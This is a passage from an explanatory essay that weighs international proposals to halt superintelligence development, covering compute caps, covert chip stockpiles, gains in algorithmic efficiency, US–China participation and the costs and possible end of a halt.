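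MIRI's treaty is more intrusive than Plan A. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not affect gamers, since 160 graphics cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would be legal, but it would apply to many universities and small companies. Researchers would also face interviews and attention from intelligence agencies because of what they know, which is closer to Cold War secrecy than to medicine regulation.

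Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the current course is worse because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is far away, people would live under the surveillance for many years and get little protection in return.

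### Secret sites

If inspectors found 98.5% of today's 15 million H100-equivalents, 225,000 would stay hidden. A tenth of those, running together at full speed, would reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 hours. They would draw roughly 15 megawatts, no more than many factories, so electricity records alone might not reveal them.

To get from one secret training run to superintelligence, a covert project would also need skilled researchers, many experiments and years without a leak. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives such a project a less than 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough. The deal would slow America down, and a reader objects that hiding chips would therefore benefit China even if the project failed. But China would get the same benefit by complying, and if inspectors found the chips, it would be back in a race it was losing.

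The low estimate depends partly on Plan A's legal projects continuing to improve, which keeps them ahead of any secret project. Under a Halt, the legal projects stop improving, so a secret one catches up. A Halt therefore needs more thorough inspections than Plan A, and they must become more thorough each year.

The inspection equipment is another weakness. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost only single-digit billions of dollars. But Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, according to the project's own assessment, core verification work is not started or not on track. He adds that both countries would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's initial declarations, so the deal would be less "trustless" than its supporters claim.

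### Better algorithms

According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months a developer within the cap of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1. After four years, a legal training run would achieve as much as the 100-day run described in the introduction would today.

The coalition could lower the cap to compensate, but after five years it would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in three days. Inspectors would then have to police small clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be wrong in any case, so they want to restrict research instead.

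Research bans are also difficult, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. A ban also has to keep discoveries secret everywhere, and it could hide information the public needs. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader proposes penalties for researchers who share new methods. One of the scenario's authors replies that such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

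Slowing research would still help, even without stopping it. If efficiency doubled each year instead of tripling, it would take more than six years, instead of four, before a run within the cap could match the introduction's 100-day run.

### If a major power refuses

The day before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed unaware that the word has a specific meaning in AI, but he clearly opposed slowing the industry.

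No design in this section works without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Most countries depend on American or Chinese technology and might yield to sanctions, but neither superpower could force the other to stop without risking war.

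Supporters reply that governments can change their minds quickly after a disaster, and that they will need a plan when they do. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, which commit nobody to a Halt. Alexander thinks China might accept an enforced tie because it is currently behind. By the same logic, the United States has less reason to agree, unless it fears losing control of AI more than losing its lead.

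### What the world would give up

A Halt would delay any benefits that more capable AI could bring, including treatments for deadly diseases. Plan A's supporters also worry that a very long delay would leave the world exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

How long a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely catastrophe is. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths but has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Each year of delay would allow 30 million preventable deaths, while removing the risk would save an expected 800 million lives, so a delay of up to about 27 years would be worthwhile. If the risk is 1%, the limit falls to less than three years. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay, while a Halt that removed only part of the risk would justify a shorter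 one.

Experts disagree on the probability. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The best reply to the objection is that a Halt would not take away existing models, which people are still learning to use well. These models could bring many benefits for years, though probably not the most dramatic cures.

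### A halt with no agreed end

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions when AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several conditions, including a years-long record of solving AI safety problems and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. But researchers may never agree that they can control something nobody has built, and countries that benefit from the Halt could always ask for more proof.

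A Halt could also end too early. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a Halt collapsed after ten years, countries might restart the race with more chips than before and trust each other less.

MIRI replies that a long Halt can always be shortened, whereas nobody can undo a fatal mistake. This justifies planning for decades, but the treaty need not make the Halt open-ended. The Executive Council could review the limits every five years against published safety tests and raise the training cap in steps, for example from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Each step would be small enough to reverse if the new models proved dangerous, as long as nobody had published their weights.
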